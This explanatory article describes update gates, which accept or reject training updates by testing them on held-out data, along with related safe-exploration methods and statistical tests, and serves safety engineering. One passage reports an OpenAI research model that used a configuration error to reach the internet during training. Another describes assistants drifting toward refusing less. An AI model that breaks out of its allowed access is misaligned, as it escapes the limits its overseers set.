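# Gating parameter updates on held-out evaluation as a form of safe exploration in model training

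## What an update gate is and how it makes exploration safer

An update gate is a rule for accepting or rejecting changes to a machine-learning model's parameters during training. Each time training produces new parameters, the gate scores the changed model on held-out data, which is data not used in training. The new parameters replace the current ones only if the score meets a condition the developers set beforehand. Otherwise, training continues from the current parameters. Developers use such gates to stop a long series of small changes from making a model worse, including in ways that matter for safety.

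### Why training has to take risks

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. In the most common training method, gradient descent, a program runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The calculation accounts only for that batch and that loss. A step that improves a model's mathematics can also change how it answers a request for malware, because both behaviours depend on the same weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that no barrier separates the weights that carry safety training from those that carry capabilities.

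Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model can learn only about behaviour it has tried. Nobody gives it the right answers. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. To learn, it must sometimes do things that look worse than its current best guess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, calls this exploration. A bad experiment in a video game only loses points, but one with a robot helicopter can fly it into the ground. The simplest methods explore by picking some actions at random, without regard to danger. More sophisticated methods follow one experimental strategy for longer and could do more damage than random actions, since a bad plan gets further when it is carried through consistently. DeepMind (2019) described a related problem in which an agent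 that learns from people's judgments of its own behaviour has to enter an unsafe state before anyone can tell it that the state is unsafe.

Safe exploration is learning by trying new behaviour while keeping the harm done during learning within a limit. Methods available in 2016 included hard-coded overrides (such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground), practice in simulators, human demonstrations, and confining the agent to situations from which it can recover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also briefly mentions methods that use existing data to find an update to the policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that is good with high probability. The update gate is closest to these last methods.

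Exploration can refer to two activities, one within an episode and one across episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or a maths problem. Within an episode, an agent explores to find out what situation it is in, as when a coding assistant lists the files in a folder before editing one. Ordinary reward encourages this because looking first usually leads to a better result. Across episodes, the training procedure gathers varied attempts to determine how the policy itself should change. Individual attempts may earn less reward as a result, so developers have to build in the variety deliberately.

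Researchers disagree about what "safe exploration" should cover. Some define it as never making an accidental mistake, others as making exploration across episodes less harmful. Much of the work fits both definitions. For example, Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated environments with goals to reach and hazards to avoid, counts violations throughout training, not just those of the finished agent. When a system learns continuously from live use, the boundary between episodes becomes less clear, so the two definitions are harder to tell apart.

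A round of training is a step of exploration across episodes, because it produces a new policy whose behaviour nobody has yet seen in full. An update gate works at this level, limiting how long a bad policy stays in use rather than selecting safer actions within an episode.

Harmful drift is a gradual worsening of safety-relevant behaviour over successive updates, none of which need be disastrous on its own. A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. Because the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gives way a little sooner each time. After thousands of conversations it refuses less readily, although nobody attacked it. The Initiative considers continual learning at scale some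 way off for the most advanced models, but the mechanism does not depend on live users. Any reward that slightly favours compliance could have the same effect in ordinary training.

### The loop

The currently accepted model is the incumbent. A round of training starts from it and produces a changed model, the candidate. The gate evaluates the candidate, usually side by side with the incumbent on the same questions, and decides. The winner is the incumbent of the next round. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write this as

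$$\Theta_t = \begin{cases} \widetilde{\Theta}_t & \text{if } A_t = 1 \\ \Theta_{t-1} & \text{if } A_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\Theta_{t-1}$ is the incumbent before round $t$, $\widetilde{\Theta}_t$ is the candidate, and $A_t$ is the decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. What training proposes in round $t$ depends on everything that happened earlier, including the earlier decisions. This is why a wrong acceptance can cost more than one bad round: later candidates start from the worse model, and the loss may last to the end of the run.

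The formula does not specify what $\Theta$ is, and readers can easily mistake results about one kind of gate for results about another. Gao and colleagues gate changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memory and tools around a language model whose weights stay fixed. *VACE* (2026) alternates between training the weights and revising the harness, but it gates only the harness revisions and keeps the updated weights regardless of their score. A company that tests a finished model before launch is gating its release. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) gates weight updates. An automated agent trains a candidate, scores it on the same validation questions as its parent, and returns to the parent if the score has not improved.

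Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, describe a gate on changes to a model's weights. The language model Qwen3.8-27B writes small programs that edit its own weights without gradient descent, though the gate would work the same way on candidates from ordinary training. In each round the model produces eight edits. The gate scores every edit on 500 maths problems, with four sampled answers per problem, and merges the edit with the largest gain over the current model, provided the gain is above zero. Over the first four rounds the accepted edits added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points. Accuracy did not change in the fifth round, so under the rule no edit qualified and the current model stayed. The third gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000, which was enough to change the model permanently because the rule accepts any improvement.

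### Four sets of data

A gate needs data that training has not touched, and a careful design goes further and divides the data into four separate sets.

- **Training data** produce the candidates.
- **Development data** help to shape the candidates and to pick the most promising one.
- **The gate set** decides whether that candidate replaces the incumbent.
- **The audit set** never influences a decision and serves only to check the final result.

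A small experiment by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, shows why development data is kept separate from the gate set. They trained an image classifier, then trained three copies of it further, each with a different learning rate (the size of the training steps). They used development images to pick the best branch. The gate then compared that branch with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The first candidate gained 11.69 points on the development images and 11.95 on the gate set, and became the incumbent.

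The second round started from this new model, now the incumbent. The best branch scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent on the development images. On the fresh images used at the gate, it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the incumbent stayed. Choosing the best of several branches on one set of images favours branches that were lucky on those images, and testing on fresh images removes that advantage.

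| Role | Wu and colleagues (images) | Zhang and Li (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 49,977 | 13,238 in each round |
| Development | 13,769 | 500, drawn afresh in each round |
| Gate | 49,968 | 500 |
| Audit | 12,804 | 500 |

On the audit images, Wu and colleagues' initial model scored 65.36%, the accepted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%. The rejected model was about as good as the accepted one, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy. Two decisions in one run are too few to estimate how often such a gate errs, but they show that the full process can run on real weights.

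The audit set is needed because information about the gate set leaks into the search. In the self-editing experiment, the model never sees a gate problem, but later rounds receive every earlier candidate's gate score and the number of problems it fixed or broke. After five rounds, Zhang and Li found a gain of 2.50 points on the gate set and 1.45 on the audit set. The audit figure is the one to quote, although with 500 problems in each set, chance may account for part of the gap.

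### What a gate protects

A gate controls which parameters are kept and used to act next. This gives it considerable control in reinforcement learning, because the policy that is kept generates the attempts used for training in the next round. The gate rejects a candidate that has become worse in a way it measures, if the decline is large enough to detect.

The gate does not restrict what the candidate does while it is being trained or tested. Between two decisions a run may take hundreds of gradient steps, and every intermediate version can act in the training environment. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening security. Rejecting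 those weights at a later gate would have been too late to prevent that access. Containing a candidate while it learns is a separate task and part of OpenAI's aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

Rejecting an update does not undo everything, even inside the training programme. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can often restore an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but may not recover the computing time already used or the opportunities a different path would have opened.

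### Penalties, early stopping and release tests

Three more familiar safeguards resemble an update gate. The first is a penalty in the loss for harmful answers. It influences which candidate updates training produces, but it is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh it, and training applies it to training data. A gate can reject any update that exceeds a limit on harm, whatever its task score, and it measures harm on held-out data. The two work well together because a penalty that produces better candidates leaves the gate with fewer to reject.

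Early stopping ends a training run when its results on held-out data begin to decline, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of checkpoint selection within a run from accepting changes across successive cycles. When an update gate rejects a change, training continues from the last accepted model instead of ending.

A single test before release covers the model people will use only if developers freeze the weights before the test and deploy them unchanged. Any later update produces a model that the test did not cover. Frontier safety policies, in which leading AI companies set out how they manage severe risks, already call for more than one test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment. But an evaluation during training is an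 update gate only if the run returns to the earlier weights after a bad result.

### Three candidates and two rules

A gate's rule determines which candidate models it accepts. In a hypothetical example, the incumbent solves 70% of its tasks and gives a harmful answer to 2.0% of a set of risky prompts, and a round of training yields three candidates. Under Rule 1, the gate accepts any candidate with a higher task score. Under Rule 2, it accepts a candidate only if the harmful-answer rate does not rise and the task score falls by no more than two points.

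| Model | Task score | Harmful answers | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 2.0% | | |
| Candidate A | 74% | 2.6% | passes | fails |
| Candidate B | 71% | 1.8% | passes | passes |
| Candidate C | 69% | 0.8% | fails | passes |

If the gate installs the passing update with the highest task score, it installs A under Rule 1 and B under Rule 2. Five rounds of updates like A would all pass Rule 1 and together raise the harmful-answer rate from 2% to 5%, even though the gate worked as designed.

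Some existing systems use rules with two conditions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that revises the filters and prompts around a language model, and accepts a revision only if neither unsafe answers nor refusals of harmless requests increase. For models that control robots, *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) uses thresholds closer to Rule 2. A checkpoint qualifies if the robot succeeds at the unwanted behaviour at most 10% of the time and scores at most ten points below the original model on the skills it should keep. Rule 2 instead allows a loss of two points per round relative to the latest incumbent, so the task score could fall by up to twenty points over ten rounds. If no checkpoint qualifies, the robot procedure selects the least bad one, whereas an update gate would keep the incumbent.

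The table treats every percentage as exact, but a real gate can only estimate them. On 500 risky prompts, the incumbent's 2.0% is ten harmful answers and B's 1.8% is nine. That difference could easily reverse on another 500 prompts, so a usable gate needs a confidence bound around each rate, and stricter bounds if it repeats the test over many rounds.

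## What is checked, how often, and what happens when a candidate fails

Every gate decision requires an evaluation, which takes computing time, so developers have to choose how much training to allow between decisions. They also have to choose what to do with an update that fails, since discarding it is only one of several options.

### How much training one decision covers

A gate can check a single gradient step, an adapter merge, a checkpoint or a whole round of policy improvement. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, training produces two thin matrices, and merging adds their product to one of the model's weight matrices. In a round of policy improvement, the current policy generates attempts, and training on those attempts produces a new policy. Some board-game programs gate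 each round by playing the new network against the old one.

The table compares the four for a hypothetical run of 10,000 gradient steps. Each evaluation uses 2,000 sampled answers, as many as Zhang and Li's gate uses.

| Unit | Timing of the check | Answers needed | Unchecked change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | After every step | 20 million | 1 step |
| Adapter merge | 20 adapters, 500 steps each | 40,000 | The whole training of one adapter |
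| Checkpoint | Every 500 steps | 40,000 | 500 steps |
| Round of policy improvement | 10 rounds, 1,000 steps each | 20,000 | 1,000 steps |

Most of the 20 million answers in the first row would be of little use to the developers, because one step changes a large model too slightly to measure. Suppose that training raises the harmful-answer rate by 0.006 percentage points per step. After 500 steps, the rate has risen from 2% to 5%, or from 10 harmful answers to 25 on a set of 500 risky prompts. Each step adds an average of only 0.03 harmful answers, so a gate that compares each model only with the one before it could pass all 500 steps. Checking every step makes more sense where an evaluation is exact and takes little compute, as with a small controller in a simulator.

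Long intervals between checks make the change in the model easier to detect, but developers lose more training when a candidate fails. If a checkpoint fails after 500 steps, they lose any improvements from those steps along with the harm. A failed adapter is easier to deal with because the main model has not yet changed.

Evaluation also takes more computation as the number of candidates grows. Zhang and Li's system scores eight edits per round, which takes 16,000 answers, and scoring the incumbent takes another 2,000. Each answer can be up to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

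### Discarding the candidate

The simplest response to a failure is to delete the candidate and keep the current model. SelfWrite, Zhang and Li's self-editing system, does this with every edit that does not win its round, and stops after three consecutive rounds without a winner. A rejected edit has no lasting effect on the weights, but its program stays in a searchable record so the system can learn from it in later rounds.

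SelfWrite uses three separate sets of 500 problems: a "screen" set for developing edits, a gate set, and an audit set. To design an edit, the model answers every screen problem four times, studies its own reasoning, and compares its internal activity on right and wrong answers. On the audit set, the final model gained 1.45 points in accuracy and solved 11 more problems at least once in four attempts. These results come from one run on mathematics, and Zhang and Li did not measure whether the edits affected safety.

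The system calculates a 95% confidence interval around the gain for every candidate, but the acceptance rule does not use it. Requiring the whole interval to lie above zero would have needed no extra answers and would almost certainly have rejected the third edit, which gained only 0.10 points.

SelfWrite also limits the size of an edit before testing it. The change to any weight matrix may be at most 10% as large as the matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. This screens out drastic edits with little compute, but the limit applies to each edit separately, so four accepted edits could together change a matrix by up to 46% of its original size.

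### Shrinking the update

A failed update may still contain something useful, and a smaller version of it might pass. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built a gate for LoRA merges that searches for such a version. The user picks a measure of forgetting $f$ and a budget $\epsilon$, and the gate merges the adapter in full if $f \leq \epsilon$. Otherwise it looks for the largest scaling factor $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 that satisfies

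$$f(\alpha \cdot W_{\text{LoRA}}) \leq \epsilon$$

where $W_{\text{LoRA}}$ is the weight change from the adapter. If even the smallest version exceeds the budget, the gate rejects the merge.

The search repeatedly halves the range of possible factors. In a hypothetical case, the full adapter lowers accuracy by 10 points, the budget is 7 points, and the loss shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. The search first tries 0.55, which loses 5.5 points and passes. It then tries 0.775, which fails, and 0.66, which passes. After five trials it has reached 0.69, close to the true limit of 0.70. Hoy and Celik use five evaluations for this search, so a merge that fails at full size takes about six times as much evaluation as one that passes.

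The method works best if forgetting rises steadily with $\alpha$, because otherwise the search can miss a larger factor that would have passed. With a small gate set, every extra trial is also another chance to pass by luck.

Hoy and Celik compared three measures of forgetting, all based on "anchor" questions about material from earlier edits:

- **Accuracy loss** is the fall in the share of anchor questions that the model answers correctly, as graded by another language model.
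- **Bits increase** measures lost confidence. Each model answers the questions, and the gate calculates how much probability it gave to its own words. A budget of 0.08 bits per token requires the changed model to stay about 95% as confident as before. A model that is confidently wrong can pass.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the changed model's word probabilities have moved from the original ones. It registers a harmful change and a useful one alike.

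They tested the gates on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Each gate went through 12 runs of eight edits, and each edit taught the model material from a set of factual reading questions. The first edit in a run had no earlier material to protect, so the gate acted only on the other seven, or 84 merges across the 12 runs. They tried two budgets for each gate.

| Measure | Budget | Total gain | Merged in full | Shrunk | Rejected |
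|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss | 7 points | +0.397 | 43 | 41 | 0 |
| Accuracy loss | 10 points | +0.330 | 51 | 33 | 0 |
| Bits increase | 0.08 | +0.216 | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| Bits increase | 0.06 | +0.147 | 23 | 59 | 2 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 | +0.154 | 60 | 15 | 9 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | −0.201 | 42 | 25 | 17 |

The best result, +0.397, is the sum of the accuracy gains on the eight edits, measured at the end of a run against the unedited model. Average accuracy rose from about 33% to 38%, or five points per edit. The scores for individual edits have standard errors of about five to ten points, so the ranking of the gates is uncertain.

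The main results also show only the better of the two evaluations for each gate, which makes every gate look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test. Hoy and Celik's experiment shows that a model can keep learning while a gate shrinks about half of its updates. They report no run that merged the same edits without a gate, so the amount of forgetting the gate prevented is unknown. They also tested the gate only on forgotten facts, although the same algorithm could use a harmful-answer rate as its measure.

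### Step limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has used smaller steps as a safeguard for much longer. An algorithm estimates how good an action is from situations that its current policy reaches. A very different policy reaches other situations, where those estimates may be wrong. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by mixing a little of the new policy into the old one, a method they called conservative policy iteration:

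$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'$$

At each decision the agent follows the proposed policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the current policy $\pi$ otherwise. They proved a lower bound on the resulting change in expected reward $\eta$:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \geq \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

$A$ is the proposal's average advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than the current policy's in the situations the current policy reaches. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards, and $m$ is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of the proposal in any one situation. The subtracted term accounts for the new situations the mixed policy will reach. It shrinks as $\alpha$ does, so if $A$ is positive, a small enough step always improves the expected reward.

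Conservative policy iteration contains a kind of gate. Before each update, the algorithm estimates $A$ from newly sampled attempts, and it stops for good if the estimate is too low. With a chosen probability, every update in the run is an improvement. This requires very small steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the accuracy parameter is 0.1 and the estimated advantage is 0.2, the formula gives $\alpha \approx 0.004$, so the agent follows the new policy in about one decision out of 240.

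*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound from mixtures to any new policy. The new bound subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty's multiplier is 39,600, which would again force tiny steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence, which permits larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee. TRPO still tended to improve steadily in simulated walking and swimming and in Atari games.

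TRPO collects attempts with the current policy and uses them to build a surrogate, a formula that predicts the new policy's reward as if it reached the same situations as the old one. It then calculates a step from simplified versions of the surrogate and the divergence limit. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, because of these simplifications, the step may break the limit or fail to improve the surrogate. TRPO therefore runs a line search, in which it checks the step against the full formulas and multiplies it by a fixed fraction until it passes.

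This resembles STABLE's search, but TRPO checks the step on the same attempts that produced it, so a step that exploits a lucky accident in those attempts will look good. The surrogate is also a prediction, which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a first-order approximation, accurate only near the old policy. Even a step within the limit can reduce performance, though *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds the reduction in terms of the limit.

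PPO, a popular successor to TRPO, is looser still. It removes the incentive for large changes to the probability of an action, but *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this does not formally limit how far the policy can move. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the guarantees behind mainstream reinforcement learning hold only for policies stored as tables or something close to that, whereas large models are neural networks.

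A held-out check runs the new policy on fresh tasks, so the score doesn't benefit from lucky accidents in the training attempts and includes what happens in situations that only the new policy reaches. The check can also measure harm that the reward leaves out. A step limit is still useful because it restrains changes in behaviour that the gate set does not test. Developers can use the limit to keep each candidate close to the incumbent and the gate to decide whether to accept it.

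### Projecting the update into a safe region

Projection replaces an unsafe update with the closest one that appears safe, so unlike shrinking, it can change the update's direction. SCPO, the method in Cao and Borrelli's (2025) *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, applies projection to every gradient step. It measures safety with one or more scores $g$, where zero or less means safe. It needs to calculate these scores for given weights, but it does not need a formula for how they depend on the weights.

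In each iteration, training proposes an ordinary gradient step and SCPO measures the safety of the weights that the step would produce. It adds the result to a short list of recent weights and their scores. It then searches the combinations of directions in this list for the one closest to the proposed step that still satisfies a cautious condition:

$$g(\theta_t) + \nabla g(\theta_t)^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \leq 0$$

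$\theta_t$ is the current weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change. The first two terms predict the new safety score by extending the current slope in a straight line. The third is a margin for error, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change. The slope is also unknown, so SCPO estimates it from the list and adds a further margin. The size of the search depends on the length of the list and the number of safety scores, so it stays small even for a model with many weights.

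The safety argument works by induction. The first model is safe, for instance because it copies a trusted controller. Any change that satisfies the condition turns a safe model into another safe model, so every accepted model is safe. Making no change always satisfies the condition, so the method always has a permitted option.

The argument holds only if $L$ is large enough. Cao and Borrelli set $L$ from the steepest change they have observed and raise it when they find a violation. The initial value can be too low, so an unsafe model could pass before they raise it. The proof also covers only the accepted weights. To test a proposed step, SCPO has to run weights that may be unsafe, so for a physical machine the test should be run in a simulator.

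Cao and Borrelli tried the method in two small experiments. In the first, a network learned a wavy curve that exceeded a limit of 1.4 in places. The trained network followed the curve up to the limit and flattened out there, staying within the limit at all 64 points checked. A version with a penalty for exceeding the limit still exceeded it at some points.

In the second experiment, a network controlling the position and speed of a simulated object began as a copy of a safe controller and moved towards a deliberately bad one by imitating it. After training, it could still stabilise the object from the starting points where the safe controller could. SCPO checked safety on a grid of 2,500 states, so its guarantee does not cover the states in between. A language model has no obvious grid of all prompts. Cao and Borrelli suggest checking a selected set of worst cases instead, but leave open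 how to choose it.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If training has already continued from a bad update, the developers have to load an older checkpoint. A problem can begin well before a gate detects it, so the checkpoint they need may be from several decisions earlier, and keeping only the latest incumbent is risky.

Loading the old weights does not by itself return training to its old state. An optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, usually has a memory. The widely used optimiser Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. With a common setting, it updates the first average at every step by

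$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient. After 100 steps on a branch that the gate then rejects, almost all of $m$ comes from that branch. If the developers restore the weights but keep $m$, the next steps push the old model in the rejected direction again. Even if every later gradient were zero, the remaining average would move the weights by about nine times the length of the last step, since $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$.

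Clearing the optimiser's memory causes a different problem, because a fresh Adam optimiser's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Fully restoring an earlier state therefore requires the optimiser's averages from the same moment as the weights, along with the step counter that sets the learning rate. Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, so a complete checkpoint holds about three times as many numbers as the model alone. Developers also need to save the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator.

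If developers restore the full training state and change nothing, training will largely repeat the steps that led to the failure. They need to change something, such as the order of the data or the learning rate.

SelfWrite does not use an optimiser, so it avoids the optimiser problem, and it stores every accepted edit. But subtracting an edit may not restore the earlier weights exactly, because each merge rounds them to 16-bit numbers. Reapplying the earlier edits to the original model is more reliable.

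### Raising a penalty instead

Developers can also keep every update and make training more cautious when it looks risky. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, do this while fine-tuning language models, that is, training existing models further on new examples. Their loss combines the error on the new examples with a KL penalty for moving away from a safe reference model. The weight of the penalty changes during training:

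$$\beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The risk score $s_t$ runs from 0 to 1. It comes from either a second language model that judges the answers or a small classifier that uses the internal activity of the model being trained, before that model answers. When the risk is high, the penalty gets more weight and the new examples get less.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues trained five models, each with three to eight billion weights, on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from under 9% to over 96% in every model. The final share was between 4% and 14% with a fixed penalty, and between 2% and 9% with the adaptive penalty. For one model, the two penalties gave the same result.

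The risk score depends on the current training batch, so if a batch looks harmless, the penalty stays weak even if the model's answers to other prompts have become worse. Like other penalties, the adaptive penalty sets no firm limit on harm. In another test, the researchers used 100 examples to train models to see themselves as absolutely obedient. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 3% to 23% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 16% with the adaptive penalty. A gate with a 5% limit on the same prompts would have rejected both models.

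## Testing a single candidate on held-out data

A gate scores each candidate on only a sample of questions, so developers need a rule for how large a score difference must be to affect the decision. The rule should limit the probability of false acceptance, or accepting a candidate that is worse than the rule allows.

### Why comparing two scores is not enough

The gate in *Enmo Safety*, which evaluates changes to prompts and filters rather than weights, once rejected a revision because an answer was missing. The current version and the candidate had each given 1 unsafe answer, but a platform error had deleted one of the candidate's other answers. The candidate's unsafe rate was therefore 1 in 89 (1.12%), compared with 1 in 90 (1.11%) for the current version, and the gate rolled the revision back because of this increase. The developers then restricted the comparison to prompts that both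 versions had answered, and the revision passed.

That repair did not make the gate less sensitive to chance. The same gate later rejected a redesign because unsafe answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models under test, rose from two to three. On 290 new items, the rejected redesign was at least as safe as the accepted version with both models and refused no more harmless requests. One run on 290 items cannot establish that the redesign was better, but a rule that can reject a candidate over a single answer will often reject good ones.

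A gate that rejects a candidate model whenever it gives more harmful answers than the incumbent on a small held-out set will often reject good updates and accept bad ones. Suppose that both models give harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and the gate tests each on 90 prompts with independent results. The gate will reject the candidate about 39% of the time, although it is as safe as the incumbent. If the candidate's true rate is 3% instead, it will still pass about 43% of the time.

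### A bound for one comparison

A better rule starts by giving both models the same $n$ questions. If each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, the difference $d_i$ between the candidate's score and the incumbent's on question $i$ lies between −1 and 1. The gate measures the average difference $\bar d$ on these questions, but the developers care about $\mu$, the average difference over all the questions they could have drawn. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $\bar d$ is likely to be from $\mu$, but it applies only if the questions are independent and the developers chose the candidate before looking at the gate set.

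For any positive number $\lambda$, the probability that $\bar d$ exceeds $\mu$ by at least $t$ satisfies

$$P(\bar d - \mu \geq t) \leq e^{-\lambda n t} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (d_i - \mu)}\right]$$

Because each $d_i$ lies in an interval of width 2, each factor in the product is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2}$. The whole right-hand side is then at most $e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/2}$. This is smallest at $\lambda = t$, where it equals $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting that equal to the permitted error probability $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

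$$\mu \geq \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

A gate that requires improvement accepts the candidate only if the right-hand side is above zero. The middle column of the table shows the observed gain needed for acceptance at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Questions | Gain needed, Hoeffding | Gain needed if the models' results differ on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.9 points | about 2.3 points |
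| 1,000 | 7.7 points | about 1.6 points |
| 25,000 | 1.5 points | about 0.3 points |
| 60,000 | 1.0 point | about 0.2 points |

Wu and colleagues' first image classifier gained 11.95 points on 25,000 draws and would pass easily. None of the four edits that Zhang and Li's system accepted would pass, since the largest gain was 1.20 points on 500 problems. Answers to the same problem are not independent, so sampling four answers per problem is not equivalent to testing on 2,000 problems.

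The table gives the measured gain a candidate needs to pass the gate. A candidate whose true gain is exactly one point would measure below one point about half the time, so even with 60,000 questions it would have only an even chance of passing.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so much data because it allows for the worst case, in which the differences are all −1 or 1. Two successive versions of a model usually get the same result on most questions, so most of the differences are zero, and the last column uses this fact. It also assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but not guaranteed.

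For right-or-wrong answers, the exact McNemar test avoids that approximation. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is equally good, it is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, so each of these questions can be treated as a coin toss. *Enmo Safety* reports such a comparison for GPT-5.3-Codex with and without the accepted prompts and filters. Adding them corrected 10 results and spoiled 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, so even a ratio of more than three to one is weak evidence when so few results differ.

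### Proving a gain or ruling out a loss

Requiring improvement makes sense for the skill that an update is supposed to teach. It is too strict for safety, because many useful updates leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged, and a gate with a 5% error limit would reject at least 95% of them. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin $m$. If a harmless answer scores 1 and a harmful one 0, the gate accepts when

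$$\bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} > -m$$

With a margin of two points and 25,000 prompts, the candidate passes if its observed score falls by less than 0.45 points. With 1,000 prompts, it would have to score 5.7 points better than the incumbent to show that it is not two points worse. For models that differ on 10% of prompts, the tighter calculation would allow an observed fall of about 0.4 points with the same 1,000 prompts.

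Some gates accept a candidate unless the test finds a significant decline. With a small gate set, such a gate can accept a much worse candidate. Suppose that the incumbent answers 1 of 90 prompts harmfully, and the candidate answers that prompt and four others harmfully. The rate has risen from 1.1% to 5.6%, but if the two models were equally safe, all four differences would still go against the candidate 6% of the time, so the decline is not significant at the 5% level. A non-inferiority test would reject this candidate, because these results cannot rule out a serious decline.

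A gate can combine the two tests by accepting a candidate only if one test shows a gain on the task and the other shows that any loss of safety is within the allowed limit. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because a candidate that breaks one of the conditions is accepted only if the test of that condition wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the gate rejects good candidates more often than either test alone would, because they must pass both.

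### One candidate, one test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a complete reinforcement-learning procedure around a single test. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance, usually that of the current policy, and an error probability $\delta$. The data are trajectories, which are records of the situations, actions and rewards in past episodes. The procedure then takes four steps:

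1. It sets aside four fifths of the trajectories for the test.
2. It searches the remaining fifth for one promising policy.
3. It uses the test trajectories to calculate a lower bound on that policy's performance, with confidence $1-\delta$.
4. It returns the policy if the bound reaches the required level, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Testing only one candidate policy keeps the error probability at $\delta$. If the procedure tested two policies on the same trajectories and returned either if it passed, the error probability could reach $2\delta$, and a realistic search compares far more than two policies.

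The search also predicts the lower bound each policy would get in a test with the number of trajectories set aside. It favors a modest improvement that is likely to pass over a larger one that the data cannot confirm. When trajectories are scarce, the search still tends to pick policies that only look good on the fifth of the data it uses. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing each proposed policy with the original, much as conservative policy iteration does, and choosing the proportions by cross-validation within the search data.

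They tried the procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. With a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, the procedure never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used the mixing method, and an optimal policy with 5,000. Conservative policy iteration was much slower. In a small grid world, it needed more than 1,400 trajectories, the limit of the researchers' plots, to make its first change.

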